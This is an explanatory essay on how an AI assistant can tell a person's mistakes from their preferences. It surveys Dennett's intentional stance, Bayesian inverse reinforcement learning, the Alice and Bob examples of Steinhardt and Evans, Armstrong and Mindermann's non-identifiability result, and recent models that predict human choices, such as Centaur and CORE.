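# Predictive and intentional models of people: how an AI assistant should tell mistakes from preferences

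## What are a predictive and an intentional model of a person?

A model of a person is a description, in someone's head or in a computer, that others can use to work out what that person will do or what they want. An AI assistant needs one whenever it acts on somebody's behalf. Suppose an assistant on a person's phone has a record showing that they order a takeaway at about seven every night. The assistant could make ordering easier, say by having the usual dish ready to confirm with one tap, or it could help them cook by planning meals and buying the ingredients. The record of orders is not enough to tell which would help more.

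A *predictive model* of a person is one that people judge only by how accurately it forecasts behaviour. If someone has ordered a takeaway at seven every night, "orders a takeaway every night" is a good predictive model, because they will probably do the same tomorrow. An *intentional model* explains what a person does by their beliefs, their aims and their limits in pursuing those aims. Several intentional models fit the same orders. The person might like restaurant food better than anything they could make, they might wrongly believe that a decent dinner takes two hours to cook, or they might resolve each morning to cook and be too tired by evening. If they just like the food, one-tap ordering serves them well. Otherwise the nightly order may be a *mistake*, which is a choice that fails the person's own aims because of false belief, poor reasoning or poor execution. A person's *interests*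 are whatever the assistant should promote on their behalf. Philosophers and economists disagree about what determines a person's interests, and about whether the model that forecasts a person best could be the wrong one for helping them.

### Dennett's three stances

The word "intentional" comes from the philosophy of mind, where it describes states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. It does not mean "on purpose". In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to name one of three "stances", or ways of predicting what a thing will do. His example was a chess-playing computer.

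Someone who takes the physical stance looks at the chess computer's physical state and applies the laws of nature. This is how a repairman thinks, and it is the right approach when the computer has been flooded. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the wiring and assumes that the computer will do what it is programmed to do. An opponent can rarely use either method, because a good chess program is too complicated to follow step by step. The opponent instead takes the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expecting the computer to make it.

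Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned it into a procedure. An observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires, and then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. By default, the observer should credit a person with the truths that bear on their interests and that their experience has made available to them, and with familiar basic desires, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs and self-harming desires need a special explanation. So an observer can assume that the person with the takeaways gets hungry and knows the local restaurants, but an observer who credits them with the two-hour theory of cooking should explain where they picked it up.

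Dennett argued in 1971 that the method works on people because evolution has made them broadly rational, so they mostly believe and want what they ought to. Its advantage over physics is that it needs much less calculation. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett notes that anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick is thrown at them. Predicting this from physics would require tracing the light from the brick to the eye and then the chemistry from the optic nerve to the muscles, which nobody will ever manage. *True Believers* describes a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can compute the motion of every particle. A woman answers her kitchen telephone, and from her half of the conversation the human gathers that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and will stop for wine. The human predicts that a car will pull into the drive with two people and a bottle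 of wine. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working through every junction on the route.

Dennett argues that the Martian, who sees only particles, also misses a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. The Martian does not see what those orders have in common. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just behaving in ways that the intentional strategy reliably predicts.

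Dennett's intentional stance is itself a way of predicting behavior, so a single model can be both predictive and intentional. A predictive model has to forecast accurately, by any method, while an intentional model has to describe the person's aims. That description is useful even when a statistical pattern alone would predict slightly better.

The procedure starts by assuming that a person is perfectly rational, and observers revise that assumption downward as they find flaws. Dennett noted in 1971 that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other person had not heard, or wanted something else, and only later doubt the person's reasoning. As the flaws pile up, intentional prediction becomes more cumbersome, until the observer gives up on rationality and falls back on the design stance. By 1981 Dennett had added that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory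 beliefs, the method gives no stable answer, and that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. A person who sincerely plans to cook every morning and never does comes close to that description. This is awkward for an assistant, because it most needs an answer in cases like this one.

### Four uses of a model

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), starts from a similar observation. In principle, the most predictive description of a human is in terms of atoms, but that description contains no wants or values, and nobody could use it. He then separates four things that people want from a model of humans.

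- **Predicting people.** Even here the best model depends on the question. A good model of who will laugh at a joke may be a poor model of who will finish a course of antibiotics.
- **Choosing good actions.** Sometimes the model's output is itself the thing of value. Developers train language models to predict text, but users value them for the writing they produce, and a user who likes the writing will not mind if the forecasts of real authors are a little off.
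- **Matching language and intuition.** People already talk about one another as having values, and may want a formal model with some part that corresponds to that talk. Steiner places most work on value learning here, meaning attempts to have an AI system learn what humans want.
- **Understanding cognition.** A neuroscientist may prize a model that tells a clear causal story about the mind even if nobody can run it on a computer.

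Steiner argues that no model can or should be the best for all four purposes, because effort put into one is not available for the others. He offers this as a rule of thumb, without proving it. It is still a useful reminder to specify the purpose when calling something "a good model" of somebody. The takeaway forecast, for example, is good for the first purpose and nearly worthless for the third.

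The third purpose also requires more than a description of the person. *The artificial intentional stance* points out that someone who wants to eat a strawberry thinks of it as a thing to get and eat, and that a model of that want has to describe strawberries in the same terms. Similarly, whether heating up a frozen lasagne counts as "cooking dinner" depends on what the person had in mind when they said they wanted to cook, and we can't work that out from physics alone.

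Decades of psychology experiments have treated "theory of mind", the human ability to reason about what others think and feel, as a tool for prediction. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that people also use it to plan interventions. For example, people use it to foresee that a friend will be angry after sitting in traffic, and also to choose how to cheer them up. The assistant with the takeaway record also has to choose how to intervene.

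### Policies, rewards and planners

In computer science, a *policy* is a rule for what a person does in each situation, usually given as a set of probabilities. For example, on a weekday at seven, a person might order food with probability 0.95 and cook with probability 0.05. A policy also covers situations that have not come up yet, such as an evening when the ordering app is down. A *reward function* assigns a number to how much the person values each outcome or act. The *planner* is the process, including the person's biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats inferring what people want as splitting an observed policy into a planner and a reward function. A purely predictive model needs only the policy, while an intentional model also needs this split.

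Economists use a shortcut called *revealed preference*, in which they infer a person's preferences from their choices. If someone could cook but orders food instead, the inference is that they prefer ordering. In its strictest form, this amounts to assuming a planner that never errs.

The standard theory of rational choice ranks options with uncertain outcomes by *expected utility*, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a good home-cooked dinner is worth 10 to a person, a burnt one 0 and a takeaway 6. If their cooking goes well seven times in ten, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and they should cook. If they think it goes well only half the time, they put its expected utility at 5 and order the takeaway. If the true figure is seven in ten, they are making a mistake every evening by their own values. An observer who trusted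 their choices and assumed they knew the odds would conclude that a takeaway must be worth at least 7 to them.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the usual probabilistic version in one line:

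P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the list of observed acts, each with its situation. P(R) is the prior, the observer's confidence in R before seeing any acts. P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would have acted as this one did. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one. It is how confident the observer should be in R after seeing D.

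To fill in P(D | R), the observer needs a planner. The usual choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* one, which picks better options more often, with random error:

P(a | R) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), with the sum taken over all available acts b

Q(a) is the total reward, now and later, if the person does a and chooses perfectly from then on. The number β is the rationality parameter. If one option has value 2, the other has value 1, and β is 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the chance of picking the better option is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The person picks the worse option on the other 27% of evenings.

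According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), β can take any value from zero upward. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost never err. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the parameter as the observer's degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose the best act. That confidence determines how much the observer infers from a single choice. Suppose the assistant starts out undecided between two hypotheses: the person values a takeaway at 2 and cooking at 1, or the reverse.

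| Rationality parameter β | Belief that they prefer takeaway, after one order | After seven orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 67% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

The prior matters too, but not for long. If the person has said they would love to cook more, the assistant might begin 90% confident that they prefer cooking. With β at 1, it is still 77% confident after one order, but less than 1% confident after a week of orders.

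Those seven orders carry so much weight because the calculation treats each as a separate piece of evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly assumes that, given the values of the options, the person's acts are independent of one another. This is doubtful for a habit, since Monday's order may be part of the reason for Tuesday's.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the values, so doubling every value and halving β doesn't change its predictions. A careful person who cares a little about dinner can therefore place exactly the same orders as a careless person who cares a lot.

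The Boltzmann model is nonetheless the default. The 2026 paper still calls it standard, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists uses in economics, psychology and AI. Researchers can replace it with other planners, including explicit models of irrationality, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes before adopting the Boltzmann model.

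In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a high rate of random error. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he works much harder but errs less. Both make money, and as far as betting goes, Dennett sees no need to declare either of them wrong. The default Boltzmann model resembles Jones's approach and misses the kind of order Brown finds. It treats every departure from the best option as chance, so if someone orders takeaway every evening only because they are tired, a person using the model would infer that they have a taste for takeaway.

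## Can the best predictor of a person be the wrong model for helping them?

It can, at least in principle. The Boltzmann model may correctly forecast that a person will order an eighth takeaway and still be wrong about why. That error matters to an assistant trying to help the person, though it hardly matters to a restaurant planning its evening.

Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, trace the problem to *misspecification*, which occurs when none of the models an observer considers matches the process that actually produces behaviour. Nobody observes values directly, so an algorithm trained only to predict actions can infer the wrong values without being penalised. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm built on the assumption that people know everything relevant would infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password,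 it might infer that they intend to keep resetting it.

More data would correct some errors like these, but not the one in the last of Steinhardt and Evans's three longer examples.

### Alice, the boring days and Bob

Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work or wait, and working lowers her utility by 1. If she works by the ninth day, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer wants to know R, which is how much Alice cares about finishing.

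Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models. The optimal-agent model is the Boltzmann model with an unknown amount of random error. The broader model also allows that the person may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate.

Such a person procrastinates because work seems less unpleasant when it is a day away. Suppose Alice counts anything d days away at only 1/(1 + d) of its value, and the reward for writing a paper arrives on day ten no matter which day she writes it. The effort counts as 1 if she works today but only 1/2 if she works tomorrow, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. Day nine is the last day she can work. If the reward is worth 5, it now counts for 5/2 = 2.5, which is more than the effort of 1, so she writes the paper.

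Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth. An optimal agent wouldn't wait even one day before working. If the paper were worth the effort, she would write it at once, because delay only adds a penalty, and if it weren't, she would never write it. After six days of waiting, the algorithm assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care enough about the paper to do the work. Once she does the work, neither a high R nor a low one explains the full sequence, so the algorithm attributes it to a high rate of random error. Random actions reveal nothing about a person's values, so the estimate of R returns to roughly where it was before day one.

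With the broader model, the algorithm never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring, because a hyperbolic discounter who cares a good deal would behave the same way. So on day six, an assistant using the optimal-agent model might take the paper off Alice's calendar, while one using the broader model might offer to set her an earlier deadline.

Developers can detect this error, though, because the optimal-agent model predicts Alice's behaviour on day nine poorly. They can respond by widening the set of models, as algorithms that infer biases and preferences together do.

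A wrong model is harder to catch when someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right about 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal can be right about all 100, but only if it also gets the details right. If it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it will be right about only 98 and do worse than the model that is completely wrong about the person's aim.

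The records companies hold make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. A web company would probably log that reading, but it is less likely to have a record of the student taking the exam, passing the course and getting an internship as a result.

A model with the right goal might also be the best predictor, because people's purposes can show in how they do routine things. A student working towards an exam will probably stick to the syllabus, and someone reading for fun will wander. The model would then get many small predictions right and score best under a rule that rewards well-placed confidence. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but warn that a similar expectation failed in language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models with built-in trees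 to predict the next word best. Models that treated text as a plain sequence of words did better, perhaps because the trees only made a difference in uncommon sentences. A person's long-term goals may likewise affect only a few of the choices in a log.

New situations would still reveal the mistake. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will wrongly predict that they will ignore it.

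Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that he may be in denial about his health, or may think he will relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behavior across a wide range of hypothetical situations, including the one with the perfect treatment. Bob's case has no equivalent of Alice's ninth day. Steinhardt and Evans still expect a good assistant not to promote his smoking by, for example, offering him cigarettes at random moments. They deny that this is paternalism, because it doesn't impose anyone else's values on Bob. They think a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm wouldn't learn his true values even from unlimited data on random hypothetical situations. People use what they know about addiction to judge whether Bob values smoking.

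As told, the example is a little weaker than it looks, because denial and fatalism are both beliefs. An observer could in principle find out what Bob does once somebody has convinced him that smoking is killing him and that the treatment lasts. If he quits, he resembles the person outside the closed café, whose false belief hid what they wanted. The harder case is a Bob who believes the truth about all of this and smokes anyway. Perhaps he values smoking, or perhaps he wants to stop and can't, but he smokes the same number of cigarettes in both cases.

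A smoker might tell his doctor that he wishes he had never started. A good predictor would forecast both the smoking and the complaint, but its accuracy would not indicate which of them an assistant should act on. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result along these lines, which the next section describes.

Steinhardt and Evans see one way prediction could help. People's choices may better reflect their values when they put more effort into deciding, by thinking longer, consulting experts or trying out the options. If so, it would be enough to predict what Bob would choose after sufficient reflection. This is still prediction, but someone must first decide that Bob's considered choice counts for more than the one he makes outside a shop at midnight.

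### Why accuracy leads only to imitation

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, removes the problem of prediction by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find some reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

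A machine that follows the table will only do what the person would have done, so it will order the takeaway at seven and put off the paper until day nine. To do better than the person, it needs a model of error that identifies which parts of their behaviour to leave out, which is why Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Ordinary training can't produce one, because the usual rule in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better model, gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

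Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. When people drive from one place to another, for example, they behave roughly rationally, and a little random error accounts for the rest. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. Imitation is also useful, since many people would welcome a machine that matched a good expert.

Even when an algorithm is meant to match an expert, predicting what the expert says can be the wrong goal. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) discusses algorithms that read X-rays. Developers rarely know for certain what was wrong with each patient, so they train the algorithm to predict what a radiologist said. Radiologists get tired, and by some estimates their errors are as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. An algorithm that predicted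 them perfectly would reproduce those errors. Hospitals want the radiologist's expertise, and what the radiologist says late in the day is only imperfect evidence of it. Kleinberg and his colleagues knew of no such algorithm that allowed for fatigue, and believed that developers typically didn't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

They compare the situation to sonar. A submarine crew can calculate distances from the return times of sound waves because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that physics, more echoes would not help. Similarly, more behavioural data improves forecasts of behaviour, but inferring a state of mind from behaviour also requires a theory of how that state produces the behaviour.

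Their other example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have been buying only small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry predicts what the owner will eat well, but it has removed the behaviour, buying small bags, that best showed what the owner was trying to do.

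Steiner reaches a similar conclusion by asking how engineers would train an intentional model. Suppose an AI system already has the most predictive model of the world it can build. To work with what people want, it also needs a coarser model that includes their desires. If engineers tune this coarser model for predictive accuracy, they push it towards the one the system already has, and the desires may disappear.

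Steiner illustrates this with a thermostat. In an ordinary house, it seems natural to say that the thermostat wants the whole house at a certain temperature. But if somebody blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and now it seems to want only the ground floor warm. An observer who keeps revising the description to cover more situations will eventually describe only a device that sends a signal when one voltage is lower than another. That description is accurate in every situation, but it no longer refers to wants.

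An engineer might try limiting the model's computing power, so that it treats people as having wants because this saves effort, which is Dennett's reason for doing so. Steiner is sceptical of this as well, because the psychological ideas that people use to explain one another have changed over history, so more than one set of them is evidently efficient. Steiner concludes that the system will need information from humans about how humans understand each other. Steiner offers no experiment to support this, and the historical point is limited, because people in different centuries may have explained behaviour in quite different terms and still agreed that a particular man wanted food.

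### The case that good prediction needs aims

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued that wants are harder to leave out of a model of people than Steiner suggested. Taylor said that a group of people who merely responded to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, the mathematics of devices such as thermostats. Taylor also said that someone who thinks of humans as complicated thermostats would never predict that a human would write an essay making that comparison. Steiner asked about a detailed physical simulation, which would reproduce what people do without any reference to wants. Taylor agreed that it would, given enough computing power, but said that no human could make predictions that way.

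Steiner then suggested an intermediate model, in which wanting is spread across several psychological parts that support or oppose each other depending on the situation. This model might even predict what people say about their wants, though no single part of it represents wanting.

Taylor replied with the example of a chess match between Garry Kasparov and a randomly chosen player. Anyone who knows that Kasparov wants to win and is extremely good can predict that he will win, without foreseeing a single move. Someone using a mechanical model of Kasparov's mind would have to reproduce his thinking, and so would need to be as good at chess as he is. Taylor conceded that a table of past results would also give the right answer, but such a table is not a model of the mechanism.

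Taylor largely agreed with Steiner's main point, accepting that nobody could identify a single privileged "want" directly from a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy.

Taylor's argument works well against the example of the 99 boring days. An observer with the wrong goal has to add a new exception whenever the person takes a shortcut or stops after the exam, while one with the right goal needs no exceptions. In the long run, and across enough different situations, assuming the wrong goal makes predictions less accurate. But chess suits the argument because the rules fix what the players are trying to do and Kasparov seldom fails at it. For Bob, the shortest description that fits is that he wants cigarettes. Favouring short descriptions will sometimes mean choosing a habit or a rule of thumb.

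*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) measured how well a handful of one-sentence rules, such as "pick the gamble whose most likely payoff is higher", account for people's choices between gambles. A score of 1 means that a single rule explains every choice. The floor is about 0.52, because the list includes rules that always pick the left or the right option. In the largest dataset, 686 people made between 400 and 560 choices each, and the average score was 0.545.

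That margin above the floor is small, but for about 61% of these people it was larger than a standard model of risky choice fitted to their own decisions would have produced. Three rules accounted for 82% of the margin in held-out people. Under these rules, a person focuses on the largest contrast between payoffs, focuses on the most likely payoff, and favors the option that risks less regret. Only avoiding regret looks much like an aim. The other two rules describe what catches people's attention, and an assistant that mistook them for preferences would help people pursue large contrasts between payoffs as if they wanted them.

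### How well do models without aims predict?

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested the predictive side of the question with what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Participants chose between two gambles in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the biggest earlier dataset, and were paid according to one gamble picked at random.

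Peterson and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the choices, varying the theory built into them. The simplest let people put their own value on each payoff, as expected utility theory does. Another also let them distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, which also says that people weigh gains and losses from a reference point. A network with no built-in theory received all the information about both gambles and could combine it in any way. For each model, the researchers counted how often it agreed with most participants about which gamble was better.

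| Model | What it assumes | Agreement with the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned from data | People value payoffs subjectively | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned from data | They also distort probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | They switch between ways of valuing and weighting, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Nothing | 84.81% |

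The model with no theory is the most accurate, by about 3.4 percentage points over expected utility and by less than one over the mixture. On these figures, an intentional model sacrifices little accuracy. But the mixture uses two different functions for how much money is worth to a person, one of which gives losses much more weight, and it shifts between them according to which gambles are on offer. That makes sense for forecasting, but an assistant that looks after somebody's savings would have to decide whether either function expresses what the person wants, and the forecasts would not help it decide.

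The mixture also handles separately the problems in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. Choosing the worse gamble in these problems is a mistake if anything in the experiment is. The model learns a fixed probability that people will do it, and can predict how often they will without any information about whether the choice is a mistake.

Unconstrained networks also predict choices better in settings other than gambles. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network predicted these decisions better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

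A model that explains choices by people's values can also predict well and be wrong about how they decided. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, had 2,640 people play a supplier who could aim a promotion at one of two customers. Everyone saw each customer's chance of buying, with and without the promotion. Half also saw the resulting chances of making zero, one or two sales. Models based on prospect theory, which assume that people evaluate those final chances, predicted choices well. But Hong and colleagues judged them implausible for participants who hadn't seen the final chances and would have had to work them out. Simpler formulas, based mainly on how likely the chosen customer was to buy after the promotion, described that group better. Showing people the final chances changed their choices substantially but did not raise their expected earnings.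 If an assistant used the prospect-theory model to estimate the risk attitudes of people who hadn't seen the final chances, it would be measuring their attitude to numbers they hadn't calculated.

The best-known attempt to predict people across many tasks is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on transcripts of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On a typical choice by one of them, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with about 57% for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These percentages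 are converted from the average log-likelihoods in the paper.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. When the story around a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, it assigned a probability of about 60% to a typical choice, compared with 54% for the cognitive model. In a game with three options, where the training data had included similar games with two, the figures were 66% and 38%. These results matter for the argument about aims, because a model that had only memorised habits should fail when the situation changes. But the changes were modest. Participants in all of these games were trying to collect points or treasure, and had no reason to regret it.

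Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a model that people can understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts had rated. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur predicted but this rule missed, and found that people sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did. According to the survey *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a later system called GeCCo writes short, readable models as computer code that match or exceed Centaur. An accurate model can therefore be readable, but it describes the procedure people follow, and an assistant would still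 have to judge whether that procedure serves them.

Some cognitive scientists have strongly criticised Centaur. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far more digits than any person and respond at superhuman speeds. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is becoming a model of behaviour without cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if humans hadn't produced it.

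The most informative test for an assistant is in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, where Liu and Ding (2025) removed information from the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, and the instructions tell them to learn which type grows best in each. When Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. It beat them again when the instructions were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time. Finally, Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. Centaur then had no information about the trees, the points or the participant's goal, but it still did better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks.

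Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last answer. Part of their evidence can be read differently, since a sensible forecaster would also ignore an instruction to press J if the transcript showed the participant pressing other keys. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than without it. But the result with bare key presses is hard to dismiss, and it shows that a model can predict behavior better than good theories of a task without any information about the task's goal.

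A much smaller successor, CORE, has since outperformed Centaur. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes the model, which has 452,608 adjustable parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur. CORE passes the transcript of an experiment through a stack of memories. Each memory stores the difference between its input and what it predicted, gradually weakens old associations, and retrieves whatever resembles the present situation. The model has no goals and no explicit mechanism for planning.

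Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The reported totals imply that CORE typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 52% for Centaur. The comparison favours CORE somewhat, because Centaur had trained on an older and smaller collection. When Binz and Schulz used CORE to simulate participants, it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original researchers had found in people.

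The effects the model missed include two of the six that concern planning, and Binz and Schulz attribute these misses to its lack of a planning mechanism. This gives Taylor's side some support, since one would expect a model with aims to do better at planning. Even so, one of the strongest general predictors of human choices in the laboratory has no component from which an assistant could read what a person wants.

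*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It describes Chiron, a language model trained both to predict individuals and to estimate 109 psychological characteristics, including personality traits and values. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. Those models had none of Chiron's special training, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the traits and values contributed, though it suggests that describing people and predicting them go well together. Chiron's estimates of people's characteristics had an average correlation of 0.39 with what those people reported about themselves. This was higher than for the other models tested, but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation,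 so an assistant that relied on such estimates would often be wrong about the person it was helping.

Training a model to be helpful can also make it worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a larger collection of data from 208,021 participants. They compared base language models, which are trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following versions rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

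Binz and colleagues suggest this is because developers train assistants to give correct answers, which people often don't give. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because Centaur was also trained further, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. But an assistant does seem to need separate abilities to know how its user is likely to go wrong and to know what the right choice would be. Telling the models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details hardly changed how well they predicted that individual.

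### From predicting people to working with them

All of these experiments measure the accuracy of forecasts, and none tested whether a person was better off because somebody had a good model of them. Some older research on robots and game-playing agents comes a little closer, because it examines which model of a human makes a machine better at acting alongside people.

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared two ways for a robot car to model a human. The car can treat the human as a black box and learn directly from data how they act, or it can assume that the human is an agent with goals and let this "theory of mind" guide what it learns. The researchers tested both approaches when the theory of mind was ideal and when its assumptions were wrong, which they considered inevitable in practice. The observer of Alice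 faced the same choice. Driving, however, is one of Christiano's narrow domains, and there is rarely much doubt about where a driver wants to go or whether they want to get there safely.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) introduced a test based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which a human and an AI agent make and serve soup together. The test has five kitchens that demand different amounts of coordination (*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, 2023). An agent with a poor model of its partner gets in the way and lowers the team's score. But the game's scoring rules set the goal, so the agent doesn't have to find out what its partner is trying to achieve.

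*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the kitchens, so players could make soup from onions or tomatoes, and a human who disliked onions might fetch only tomatoes. An agent trained by an existing method ignored this and added onions to its partner's tomatoes, producing mixed soups that matched no order and earned nothing. The person's behaviour made the preference clear, and an agent that allowed for such preferences could have followed it. This preference was easy to interpret because nothing else the player did suggested that they wished they liked onions, whereas Bob may well wish that he didn't like cigarettes.

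## Can behaviour alone show which acts are mistakes?

Behaviour can show which acts are mistakes only if the observer also assumes something about how people go wrong. In Christiano's "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and the full table of a person's behaviour. The problem is still hard, though easier than an assistant's real task of working from a few months of takeaway orders. Armstrong and Mindermann also grant the observer both advantages, and prove that the table is consistent with every possible account of what the person values.

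We can model a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p is their way of deciding and the reward function R gives each act in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of deciding would do exactly what this person does. An observer who already knows π would learn nothing from further watching and could only choose among the compatible pairs.

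### Any reward function fits any policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, we can define a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. This planner describes someone whose values don't influence what they do. That sounds absurd, but it is consistent with everything in the table.

Suppose a person always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

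| Pair | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person decides | What an assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless of value | Either |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever the person does | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest value | Tea |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest value | Coffee |

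The last column follows because an assistant trying to do better than the person keeps the reward function and discards the planner, which contains any mistakes. The first two pairs imply that the person has never made a mistake, and the third implies that every cup of tea was a mistake.

Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to this person and the wrong one 0. If they do like tea, they lose nothing over thirty mornings with an assistant that believes the greedy pair. An assistant that believes the anti-greedy pair serves thirty coffees, and they lose 30. One that believes the reward is zero might toss a coin each morning, and they would lose about 15. But perhaps the person would enjoy coffee more and avoids it out of a fear that no argument would remove. They would still take tea every time, but they would lose 30 with the assistant that serves it.

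Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function, even when the planner is known. Doubling every value, for example, does not change which drink is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a larger ambiguity for the standard noisy planner. An observer can assign a number to every situation, then add to each act's reward the number for the present situation minus the discounted number expected for the next one. The policy stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann regard these ambiguities about the reward as manageable, because they are either harmless, like the choice of scale, or disappear when the observer sees a person choose optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity about the planner can remain however many environments the observer sees.

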